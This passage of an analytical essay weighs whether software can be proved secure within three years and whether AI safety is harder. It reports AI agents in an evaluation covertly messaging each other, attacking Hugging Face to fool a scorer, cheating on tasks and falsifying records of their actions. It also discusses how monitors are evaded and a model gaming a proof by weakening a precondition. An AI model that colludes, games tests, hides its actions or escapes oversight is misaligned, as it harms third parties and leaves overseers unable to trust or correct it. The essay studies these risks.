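The labour estimates for premise 4 assume that people write the proofs. Until recently, people also did most of the searching for flaws. AI models can now do some of both, which could undermine the argument in two ways. If the team's models found every flaw before delivery, premise 1 would still be true but would no longer support the conclusion, because the one flaw an attacker needs would not exist. If the models wrote proofs fast enough, premise 4 would be false.

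### An attacker with 1,000 hours a year

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), worked out how much searching a defender has to do. Suppose that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester takes a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

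In his first year Paddy can expect to find

1,000 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug.

Brian finds about 10,000 bugs, but that is only 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is also about 1%. After ten years, Brian has done ten thousand times as much work as Paddy and found about 9.5% of all the bugs. Paddy has found ten, and Brian probably knows one of them, so Paddy still has the advantage.

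Anderson gives figures of 100,000 bugs and 10% for Brian's first year, but reaching them would take 100 million hours of testing. The correct figures make his point stronger.

Anderson also considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, but that still costs far less than Brian's operation. A new compiler might remove a large group of bugs at once, which is also the aim of Apple's memory tags. Or the security-critical part could be small enough to search completely, like seL4, but he expected vendors to avoid this because it would make applications harder to develop.

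### Ten billion hours of testing

Brian could also just test for much longer. After *T* hours, a given flaw has escaped notice with probability e^(−*T*/1,000,000,000), so the expected number left is

1,000,000 × e^(−*T*/1,000,000,000).

After ten billion hours of searching, about 45 flaws remain (1,000,000 × e^−10). An attacker then needs about 22 million hours (a billion divided by 45) to find one of them, which would take Paddy 22,000 years.

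Ten billion hours of testing is more than five million person-years, so nobody could hire enough people to do it. But 380,000 copies of an AI model, running day and night for three years, would supply the hours if each copy were as good as a human tester. The computing bill would be huge, though perhaps not impossible for a government to pay.

An intelligence service could also run 380,000 copies and would find one of the 45 flaws in about 58 hours, so the team has to go further. At 18.4 billion hours, the chance that even one flaw is left falls to 1%, and any search would almost certainly find nothing. On these assumptions, reaching that point takes less than twice the effort needed to make flaws hard for Paddy to find.

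Under these generous assumptions, all the flaws are equally well hidden, and finding one has no bearing on finding another. The attacker searches the same way as the defender. The team repairs every flaw immediately without adding a new one, and nobody writes new code.

### Flaws that are harder to find than others

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, dropped the assumption that all flaws are equally well hidden. A flaw that a random test triggers with probability *E* survives *t* tests with probability e^(−*Et*), as before. But real flaws have very different values of *E*. Testing removes the obvious ones quickly, and the flaws that remain are harder and harder to find. Adding up all the exponential curves, the authors showed that over a wide range the chance that the next test fails is roughly

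*k*/*t*,

where *k* is a constant for the program. So ten times as much testing makes failures only ten times rarer. An earlier study of IBM's mainframe operating systems had measured just this pattern.

The difference is very large after a long search. Suppose the times needed to find the million flaws are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1,000 hours to ten trillion. The table compares these flaws with a million that are all equally hard to find.

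| Hours of testing | Equally hidden: flaws left | Equally hidden: attacker's hours to find one | Unequally hidden: flaws left | Unequally hidden: attacker's hours to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 990,000 | 1,000 | 575,000 | 230 |
| 1 billion | 368,000 | 2,700 | 375,000 | 23,000 |
| 10 billion | 45 | 22 million | 275,000 | 230,000 |

In the last row, an attacker with 380,000 copies needs about 36 minutes. Each remaining flaw is very hard to find, but there are so many that the attacker soon finds one. To raise the attacker's effort back to 22 million hours, the team would have to test for about 900 billion hours.

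New code has a similar effect, even if all the flaws are equally hard to find. Anderson's figures for Windows 2000 are 35 million lines and a million bugs, or one bug for every 35 lines. At that rate, the seven million lines that Linux gains in three years would add 200,000 flaws. If the team spread its ten billion hours evenly over those years, it would end with about 20,000 flaws, instead of the 45 that would remain without new code. Freezing the code avoids this, but has the drawbacks described earlier.

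Brady and colleagues also observed that when one tester finishes with a program and another takes over, the second often finds important bugs quite quickly. People test what they know, so flaws outside that area survive. After a long search by one method, a team may therefore still know little about what a different method would find.

### OpenBSD and Firefox before AI

Researchers already disagreed twenty years ago about whether flaws run out in practice. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. If so, finding and patching them does little to improve the software.

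In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They collected the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each one to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 (62%) were already in the code when the study period began. At least 61% of the code had not changed in that time either, which makes the result less surprising.

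Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Only one of the seven statistical models tried fitted the data acceptably. By its estimate, the rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and people had found about 68% of the original flaws. The supply of flaws was therefore shrinking, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the flaws they would report during the study, in a system that its developers had audited thoroughly just beforehand.

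The study's weakness, as Ozment and Schechter acknowledge, is that nobody recorded how hard people were looking for flaws. If researchers lost interest in old code, reports would fall even though the flaws remained. An exponential decline, which the 45-flaw calculation depends on, did not fit the data at all.

Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, which covered 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in the Firefox browser. Both programs had become less vulnerable, but their newer code was not necessarily better than the old. Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities as OpenBSD relative to its size. This matters for a laptop because the browser is the part that most often handles data from strangers.

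### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that changed how much anyone can search for software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic kept the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their own software first. In June it announced that about 150 more would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

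One of the model's first finds was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash the system, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. The bug dates from around the start of Ozment and Schechter's study, so it survived that whole period and two more decades of attention from people who care about security more than most. A crash is less serious than a takeover, and one bug can't show how many are left. But this find is what one would expect if some flaws are much harder to find than others, or if the model searches differently from people.

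SecureWorld also lists a memory error in commercially used software that let code inside a virtual machine attack the computer hosting it. This type of flaw would defeat the protection on the laptop with separate compartments, so it strengthens the case for proving that the software keeping them apart is secure.

Most of the numbers come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report published on 22 May. By then the project's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

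The Firefox comparison is the most useful of these for the three-year task. If Mozilla had searched version 150 with the older model until it found nothing more, and had then announced that the browser was clean, many of the 271 flaws would probably still have been there. The two searches may have differed in effort as well as in the model, so the factor of ten is not a precise measure of skill. Even so, a search that finds nothing is evidence only that other searchers of the same quality would find nothing, and a better one might still find flaws.

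### Can attackers do the same?

An attacker has to do more than find flaws, because a real intrusion usually takes several steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses two simulated targets, called cyber ranges, to measure whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack from beginning to end. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both.

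That is a better test of an attacker than a count of bugs, because an error at any step can end the attack. But it doesn't show how the model would do against a well-defended system. A range must contain at least one way through, or no model could complete it, whereas the team is trying to build a system that has none.

Bruce Schneier's May 2026 essay *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, had ability comparable to that of Mythos. It adds that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. Schneier also suspects that Anthropic withheld Mythos partly because it was expensive to run, and that the announcement helped the company's valuation.

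In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research organisation Epoch AI asks whether the model was a big leap. It mentions a common reason for doubt, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of tests and its release did not cause a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the more alarming headlines, but it should not reassure the team. If Mythos is nothing special, then a leading intelligence service already has something as good. And a few quiet months after a release are weak evidence of safety, just as a car not having been stolen is weak evidence that its steering-wheel lock works.

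### Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these serious ones. Of those 1,752, they judged 90.6% to be real but agreed with the model's severity rating for only 62.4%.

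Far fewer had been fixed. Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said the number was low partly because most of the reports were less than 90 days old, the usual time allowed before publication, and because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it also said the volume of reports was a real problem. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers were overloaded, with some asking Anthropic to report more slowly.

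Schneier was unconvinced in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He found it odd that almost nothing had been fixed and objected that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its claims.

Patrick Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the project was nearly five months old. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. The project's total had risen to 26,153 findings. The ledger covered 2,736 of them and marked 202 as fixed, although Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes. Even using the higher figure, fixing all the remaining findings at the same pace would take about 25 years.

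Garrity also doubts the rate of correct findings, because the ledger lists more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. That comparison is weak evidence, since withdrawing a report takes much less time than repairing a program, and more than 2,000 reports were still with maintainers. His severity figures are stronger evidence. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos. One was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were wrong.

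A maintainer knows things that an outside checker may not, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. Somebody has to make that judgement for every report. Anthropic says in the ledger that this human review determines the speed of the whole process.

The three-year team would have an easier time than these volunteers. It owns its code, can pay people to handle vulnerability reports and has no users to protect until it delivers. The same progress report suggests how much this could help. Companies that used a publicly available Anthropic model on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The slow repairs in open source are therefore strong evidence about the safety of current software, but much weaker evidence about what a well-funded team could do before release.

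### Proofs written by AI models

A proof assistant checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, which suits AI models very well. A maintainer may waste an afternoon investigating a vulnerability that a model invented, but if the model invents a step in an Isabelle proof, Isabelle rejects it and the model tries again. The team could run thousands of copies of the model and keep whatever proofs pass. This removes the human review that held up Glasswing, and it is the best reason to think that AI could overturn premise 4.

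In three years, 500 experienced proof engineers supply 1,500 person-years of work, while the estimates for a system the size of Linux ran from 22,000 to 92,000. AI tools would therefore have to make each engineer 15 to 60 times as productive. They would also help with coordination, since nobody has to spend a year training a new copy of a model. They might even shorten the work that must be done in sequence, since people would find mistakes in a specification sooner if each failed proof took hours instead of weeks.

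AI models' success at finding flaws is not good evidence that they can prove a large operating system secure. To find a flaw, a model needs only one input that triggers it and can skip code it doesn't understand, whereas a proof has to cover every input and every line. A proof also depends on invariants that must hold across the entire kernel, so a model would have to keep track of a very large design all at once.

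People in the field seem to regard the problem as open. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for the security of AI. In the resulting list of the ten most important areas, research on generating secure code is fifth and formal verification of security properties is ninth. The verification they have in mind is modest compared with the three-year task. It would block specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations.

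### Proving the wrong statement

Even if a model could prove any true statement, the team would still have to decide which statements to prove. Suppose a programmer has left the length check out of the copying routine and asks a model to make the proof succeed. The model may add *n* ≤ 2,000 to the precondition instead of restoring the check, because that is less work. Isabelle will accept the proof, but an attacker can still send a longer message.

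A proof of the whole system would catch that trick, but it would not catch a requirement missing from the specification. If nobody wrote down that the routine must not change memory outside the buffer, a version that does so can pass. Even the best prover will not add a missing requirement, such as one that a game must not learn which websites the owner visits.

Even if proofs took no human effort, someone would still have to specify what the system should do. seL4's abstract specification took four person-months, a small part of the project. At that rate per line of code, specifying a system of 40 million lines would take about 1,500 person-years, or some 500 people working for three years. A model could draft the specifications, but someone would still have to read them and decide whether they describe what the laptop's owner wants, which is much less clear for a browser or a file-sharing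 program than for a kernel.

So AI probably makes it very likely that the small kernel from the previous section can be proved secure within three years, which was already plausible with people alone. For the large system, AI weakens premise 4 by reducing its largest number, the 92,000 person-years of work. The premise then depends on the difficulty of writing the specification, which is a smaller obstacle but harder to remove.

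### Who gains in the end

Some well-informed people expect defenders to win, including Schneier, despite his doubts about Anthropic. In the May essay, he argues that using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities will become a normal part of writing software and make programs much more secure. Developers can permanently remove a flaw before release, whereas attackers can only start looking afterwards.

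Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes a similar position in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was responding to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI hacks whatever it likes and then kills everyone. He accepts that an attacker will find a lot of bugs if no one else has a superhuman bug finder. But he argues that if such tools are openly available, developers will run them automatically on each new version and eventually find all the bugs first.

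Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than most experts, and part of his evidence is thin, since he took a trend in bug rates from a survey compiled by a chatbot. His argument about who gets to search for bugs first is stronger. He is also careful not to promise that all bugs will disappear. He expects some to remain where it is hard to state what people want, and others in parts that are not critical for security, because companies will use cheaper programming to add features.

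Neither exception worries him because he is thinking of the systems that keep people alive, but both apply to the laptop. Its owner's wishes are complicated and change from day to day, and almost any program on it can become critical when the owner uses it to open a bank statement.

One argument that AI favors attackers is that users may install a patch long after its release, a delay that Shi and colleagues point out. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website belongs to a bank. The library has a patch, but every product that contains it needs an update, and some will never get one. Schneier thinks this will make the next few years more dangerous, and that finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it.

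AI models write code as well as check it, and Gekker and colleagues warn that this can speed up the release of vulnerable software. If developers become ten times better at removing flaws but write twenty times as much code, they may still end up with more flaws than before.

Governments also have mixed motives for reporting security flaws. Anderson imagined the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a new way into Windows 2000. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would give the agency access to the computers of 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. That is a strong reason to stay silent, so the best searchers do not always share what they find with defenders.

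These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because the optimism is mostly about the long run and the pessimism is mostly about the years before it. Anthropic's progress report describes both new risks in the interim and, eventually, a world with far less hacking.

### What this means for the three years

If the optimists are right, the team is in a strong position. It tests before release, so it doesn't have to deal with old devices or slow patches, and it can spend three years searching its own code for flaws before the adversary sees the finished product. I expect such a system would be far harder to break into than any laptop on sale today. Over a longer period, with proofs for the kernel and a constant search for flaws in the rest of the code, successful attacks might become very rare.

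The team has to stop searching for vulnerabilities at the deadline, but attackers' tools will keep improving. Even if the team runs the best model available at the deadline until it finds nothing, attackers can use a better one released the following year. Schneier can reasonably expect defenders to come out ahead because an ordinary vendor would also use the new model and send out a patch, but in the three-year task a patch released after the deadline does not count.

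If the pessimists are right, the team would also have to repair or replace parts it did not write. It may freeze its own code, but the firmware in its graphics chip and the libraries in its browser come from suppliers who are working through a backlog of thousands of reports. Each part the team takes over adds to the code it must specify.

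## From operating systems to AI safety

Premise 6 is that making a very capable AI system safe is at least as hard as securing an operating system. Computer scientists prove that one problem is at least as hard as another by showing that anyone who solved the first could use the solution to solve the second. This argument applies to AI if the developer plans to confine a dangerous system to a computer. Software does the confining and the AI is the attacker, so the plan needs an operating system, perhaps a small one, that a very skilled attacker cannot break. But a developer who can build a system that doesn't try to escape may not need to confine it.

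Without the lock, premise 6 depends on a resemblance between securing an operating system and making AI safe. The resemblance has five parts. A capable AI system may search for flaws in its constraints, as an attacker does. Nobody can patch a failure on the first critical try. There is no agreed specification of "safe". People understand trained networks less well than code. Competition between developers sets the deadline.

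### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. Amber asks why security is a separate problem, since programmers already try to stop their programs from misbehaving. Coral answers that attackers choose their inputs rather than supplying random ones, a difference that also limits what testing can show. In her example, a program that takes one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs and misbehaves on 10^100 of them. Random inputs would almost certainly not trigger a fault before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may find an input that does.

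Amber concludes that the difficulty comes from facing a clever enemy. Coral says this is almost right, but that the selection of inputs is what matters. Rare inputs become likely when something searches for them, whether or not the search is malicious.

Coral then divides a security professional's skill into two parts. The easier part is "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder part is looking for the assumptions the system's safety depends on and removing them. Her example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the file in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Amber likes this because the attacker must now steal both the file and the key. If each theft had a 1% chance of success and the two were independent, both would succeed only once in 10,000 attempts. But an attacker who can read the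 disk directly can probably read both hiding places, so the chance stays close to 1%. Seven keys would hardly be better than one, and the code for hiding the seventh might contain the flaw that lets the attacker in.

The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. When somebody logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file doesn't learn the passwords directly, so the system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret. The designer still protects the file as a second line of defence, and also mixes a random value, called a "salt", into each password before hashing so that an attacker has to work on each password separately.

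To find hidden assumptions, Coral suggests that the designer write down why the system is safe without using words such as "too hard" or "enough". "Nobody can guess the password" then becomes two statements, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as unpredictable as 50 coin tosses) and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Together they limit the chance of a correct guess to about 10^12/2^50, or 0.09%. The second statement depends on further ones. If the system accepts only one guess a second on each connection, and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections and less than a month, the attacker can make no more than about 780 billion guesses.

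The exercise also shows that the limit in Coral's example covers only guesses made through the login page. An attacker who has copied the file of hashes can guess on other computers, and trying all 2^50 possibilities at a billion guesses a second takes 13 days. Designers therefore choose deliberately slow hash functions or require longer passwords.

Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to AI. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast while its programmers slept, he replied that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, so that nobody has to guess the speed. It should also use only methods that its operators have approved, instead of avoiding a list of forbidden ones. More generally, developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it found something. Such a design would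 do for AI what hashing does for passwords, but nobody yet knows how to build a very capable system that way.

### Does an AI system attack its own constraints?

Some machine-learning researchers think the security mindset doesn't suit their field. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. But if a training method produces good values 99 times in 100, there is no attacker in training to seek out the exception. Developers also shape the supposed adversary, which is the AI system itself. Users try to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, but a chatbot doesn't normally try to trick itself. Torture could make almost anybody act badly, but good people try to avoid being tortured, and an AI system with good values might likewise avoid inputs that would corrupt it.

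If this is right, the three-year team's adversary has no counterpart inside a well-trained AI system. The July 2026 Hugging Face incident is the best recent evidence on the question. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. Each agent, a copy of a model with its own task, was supposed to have no contact with the other agents or the internet. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

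The agents seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they got it. The scorer didn't check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

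This fits Coral's point about selection. The agents had no evident wish to harm Hugging Face. They were looking for any route to a passing score, and although OpenAI had relied on that search finding nothing, it was enough to find flaws that neither company knew about.

The incident also partly supports the critics. The test asked the models to attack software, which most users never do, and OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards in its customer products. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public chatbot could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Developers can therefore strongly influence whether a model behaves like an attacker, but nobody has that influence over a foreign intelligence service.

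A hundredfold reduction is still far from a guarantee. If safeguards cut the share of runs that attempt a break-in from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a company that starts 50,000 runs should expect about five attempts. The agents also influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in. A low failure rate for agents working alone may therefore be weak evidence of how a group will behave.

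### Random errors and tolerable failure rates

Neural networks also tolerate mistakes that would ruin an ordinary program. Changing one bit in a program can crash it, but a language model works almost as well after losing a few random weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Doubling a model's size usually improves it. Critics of the security analogy conclude that security habits will mislead people in machine learning, because they come from a field where tiny errors are fatal.

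But these errors are random, while those in Coral's kilobyte example are chosen. Tolerance of random damage is useful, but it is no evidence that a system will withstand a search for its weaknesses. An image classifier that copes well with random noise can still fail on the deliberately altered pictures studied in Nicholas Carlini's field. Programs that play Go better than any human have also lost to simple strategies that exploit gaps in their play.

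A different objection is that AI systems, like aeroplanes, need only be reliable enough. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, compares AI safety to aviation safety in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. About one commercial flight in 16 million has a fatal accident, so 99.99999% do not. He wants developers to be able to reach any required number of nines by spending more on safety, though he says nobody yet knows how. He also warns that aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about a hundred, and that AI developers don't have that long.

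Even aviation's rate would not be low enough for every use of AI. At one failure in 16 million, a company whose systems carried out a billion tasks a day would have about 60 failures daily. That may be acceptable if a failure means a badly written report that somebody can correct. If one failure could be irreversible, the average rate matters much less than whether that failure ever happens.

### The first critical try

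Some alignment researchers argue that developers will eventually have to trust an untested theory, because no safe test can reproduce the situation of a system that could actually seize power. Developers can study a system in the laboratory for years, but even a thousand successful trials are weak evidence about a situation that doesn't resemble them. Similarly, voters might test a man who wants to rule their country by first letting him play dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still remove him, so his good behaviour there wouldn't show what he would do with an army.

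A good theory could bridge the gap, but even good theories can fail outside the range where people have tested them. Newton's mechanics predicted the motion of planets extremely well but would give wrong answers for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The researchers who make this argument therefore recommend using the first powerful systems for tasks that are as limited as possible.

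One reply is that the AI system also has to succeed on its first try. A clumsy attempt to seize power would alarm governments, and a system that is clever in most ways can still make mistakes. This makes failures that people survive more likely to come first. A patient system could wait for a better moment, but its developers might retrain or replace it in the meantime.

The July incident was a failure of this survivable kind. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and has since strengthened its monitoring and isolation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator agrees that it was a major warning but thinks it "might be the last one we get". The months before the attack give reason to worry about how well companies use such warnings. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what the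 messages meant, and the company restarted its tests.

Barak's deeper reason for doubting that any single try must be critical is that the damage a hostile power can do depends on its strength relative to others. North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is poor and isolated. Similarly, a misaligned superintelligence would be far less dangerous if aligned systems of similar ability had most of the computing power.

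This would make the first failure much easier to survive, but only if the systems fail independently. Copies of one model share its faults, just as laptops running the same kernel share that kernel's faults, so the defending copies may join an attack too. The agents that joined the July attack came from only a few models and were cooperating with unfamiliar agents within hours.

### Alarms instead of locks

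Barak also shifts attention from preventing attacks to detecting them. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer from an AI system needs only one request to succeed, but one who wants to avoid notice must do so with every request. If a plan takes 100 steps and a monitor has a 5% chance of noticing each one, the whole plan escapes notice with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. This reverses the advantage that Premise 1 gives an attacker who needs only one flaw, because the defender now needs to notice only one step.

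The calculation assumes that the chances are independent, that somebody is watching and that the records are true. The July incident tested all three assumptions. The chances are not independent if a monitor has a blind spot for one kind of step, because it will miss every step of that kind. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests, and it noticed the activity only on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The agents also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

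OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitor after studying this incident, and the next one may look different. Alarms are still one of the most promising differences between AI and the three-year task, because an alarm that stops an attack in time can keep a flaw from doing harm.

### What "safe" would mean

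seL4's developers could state exactly what each kernel call must do. For a very capable AI system, people disagree even about the kind of thing a specification should contain. One proposal is that the system should care about human welfare and work out the rest. Barak rejects this because he doesn't want an AI system to decide that a benevolent dictatorship is best for everybody. He wants it to follow a detailed set of rules, as a professional follows a code of conduct, and to turn to general principles only where the rules leave a gap.

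An AI system should follow clear rules precisely and, where the rules are unclear, do what ordinary people would find reasonable, roughly as a jury would judge it. Barak mentions that the logician Kurt Gödel believed he had found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would permit a dictatorship. An AI system should be able to see such a loophole, but it should also be reasonable enough not to use it.

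This makes the task easier to describe and gives people something to test, but it isn't a specification that a security proof could use. A proof assistant can check that a program never writes outside a buffer, but it can check that an action is reasonable only if somebody first defines "reasonable" mathematically. Barak also acknowledges that researchers have no automatic way to find contradictions in the rules or settle unusual cases.

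Some critics think it is a mistake to demand a specification. Parents raise children without one, they argue, and a book on how to provably ensure that a child has exactly the intended goals would be absurd. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may pick up human values without anybody defining them. This is quite possible. But parents don't have a guarantee either, and society copes with the children who turn out badly because no child is much more powerful than everyone else.

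### Trained networks and ordinary code

When an overlong packet breaks the Wi-Fi driver described earlier, a programmer can find the line that should have checked the packet's length, but nobody can point to such a line in the models behind the July incident. OpenAI identified several patterns, including cheating on tasks and persisting with impossible ones. It also found that complex cheating became more common during one training run and that training had reinforced it, which "may have contributed" to the later behaviour.

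According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that to learn more, outside researchers would need to run the models in similar situations, search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed. These experimental methods can reveal likely causes and how often a behaviour occurs, but they can't yet rule it out.

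Barak doubts that people need to understand a network's internal workings. Society already controls companies and large programs that nobody fully understands, by holding them to contracts and regulations. He expects that the real algorithms inside AI systems are messy, so that any description simple enough to understand will sometimes be wrong. He may be right about ordinary safety, but the team needs a guarantee, which a company's record of keeping its contracts for years does not provide.

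AI systems are easier to understand than human attackers in one respect, because current models write out much of their reasoning in English before they act. The investigators had over a thousand transcripts, in which agents often explained why they were cheating. Intelligence services don't give their targets comparable notes from their human attackers. The agents showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but apparently not of their reasoning. Nobody knows whether future models will keep reasoning so openly.

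### Security from the start

Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (MIRI), is about projects that postpone security. Amber has invested in a company that wants to build drones for trading goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype, and Amber hopes Coral can add it then. Coral replies that nobody can add security afterwards, because every part an attacker can reach must be robust, and so must every part that interacts with those. An outside adviser would have to win an argument over each inconvenient measure, so one of the founders needs the security mindset.

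*Security Mindset*, by a security professional who writes under the name elspood, supports the same conclusion. Elspood describes testing one organisation every year and reporting each time that a web form let attackers insert their own code into a page. The developers kept writing filters against the latest attack, and elspood kept finding another that got through. The solution was to encode whatever the page displayed so that a browser would treat it as text. Elspood still recommends keeping lists of known attacks, because a long list may eventually reveal the general solution, but AI developers may not survive enough failures to compile a long one.

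Over the years, elspood found ways to prevent developers from introducing about 80% of the kinds of flaw in web applications, leaving attackers the other 20%. Elspood also required teams to think of at least three ways to misuse each new feature. The best predictor of how many flaws an organisation had was how strongly its leaders rewarded security. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a security flaw as closed without fixing it.

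Elspood judges from this experience that securing software is probably several orders of magnitude easier than alignment. The experience is good evidence that software is hard to secure, but it isn't enough to measure the difference in difficulty, since nobody has solved either problem. Elspood also admits to having only an intuition about how a misaligned AI system would cause a disaster.

Critics of the dialogues cite PayPal as a counterexample to Coral. The company succeeded largely because it became very good at fighting fraud, a problem it had not foreseen at the start. They also dispute her claim that everything must be robust. The operating system Qubes runs programs in separate virtual machines, so, to a first approximation, only the software separating them has to be correct.

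Qubes and the confinement that HACMS used on the helicopter both show that Coral's claim is too broad. But the designers of Qubes chose the separation at the beginning, which supports her main point. PayPal could lose money to fraudsters, learn from them and recover, so its success shows what a company can do with second chances. Multics shows that designing security in from the start isn't enough by itself.

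There is less evidence for Yudkowsky's suggestion that the security mindset is a rare talent many people cannot learn. The dialogues mostly illustrate it with websites that have silly password rules. Elspood also found that the mindset was hard to teach to most engineers, but that one or two people per team who had it made a great difference.

### A deadline that competitors set

Mr. Topaz is in a hurry because he fears that somebody else will sell trading drones first. Coral estimates that building a new kind of system securely takes at least two years or 50% longer, whichever is less, and she calls this very optimistic. By that rule, a project that would otherwise take three years takes at least four and a half. Better tools don't remove this disadvantage, because a careless rival can use the same tools and skip the checks.

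Customers may demand safe AI systems and make caution profitable. Barak sees some truth in this but thinks markets adapt too slowly. Elspood gives the example of the retailer TJX, whose share price soon recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history. But companies can resist the pressure, as OpenAI did when it delayed some of its most important research after the July incident.

AI developers are worse off than the three-year team in one way, because they don't know their deadline. The first critical try comes when somebody builds a sufficiently capable system, and people may recognise only afterwards that this has happened.

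### Why early effort can look useless

Amber asks Coral to help Mr. Topaz anyway, since raising his chance of success from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that effort doesn't add percentage points. It multiplies the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If *p* is the chance of success, the log-odds are

*x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

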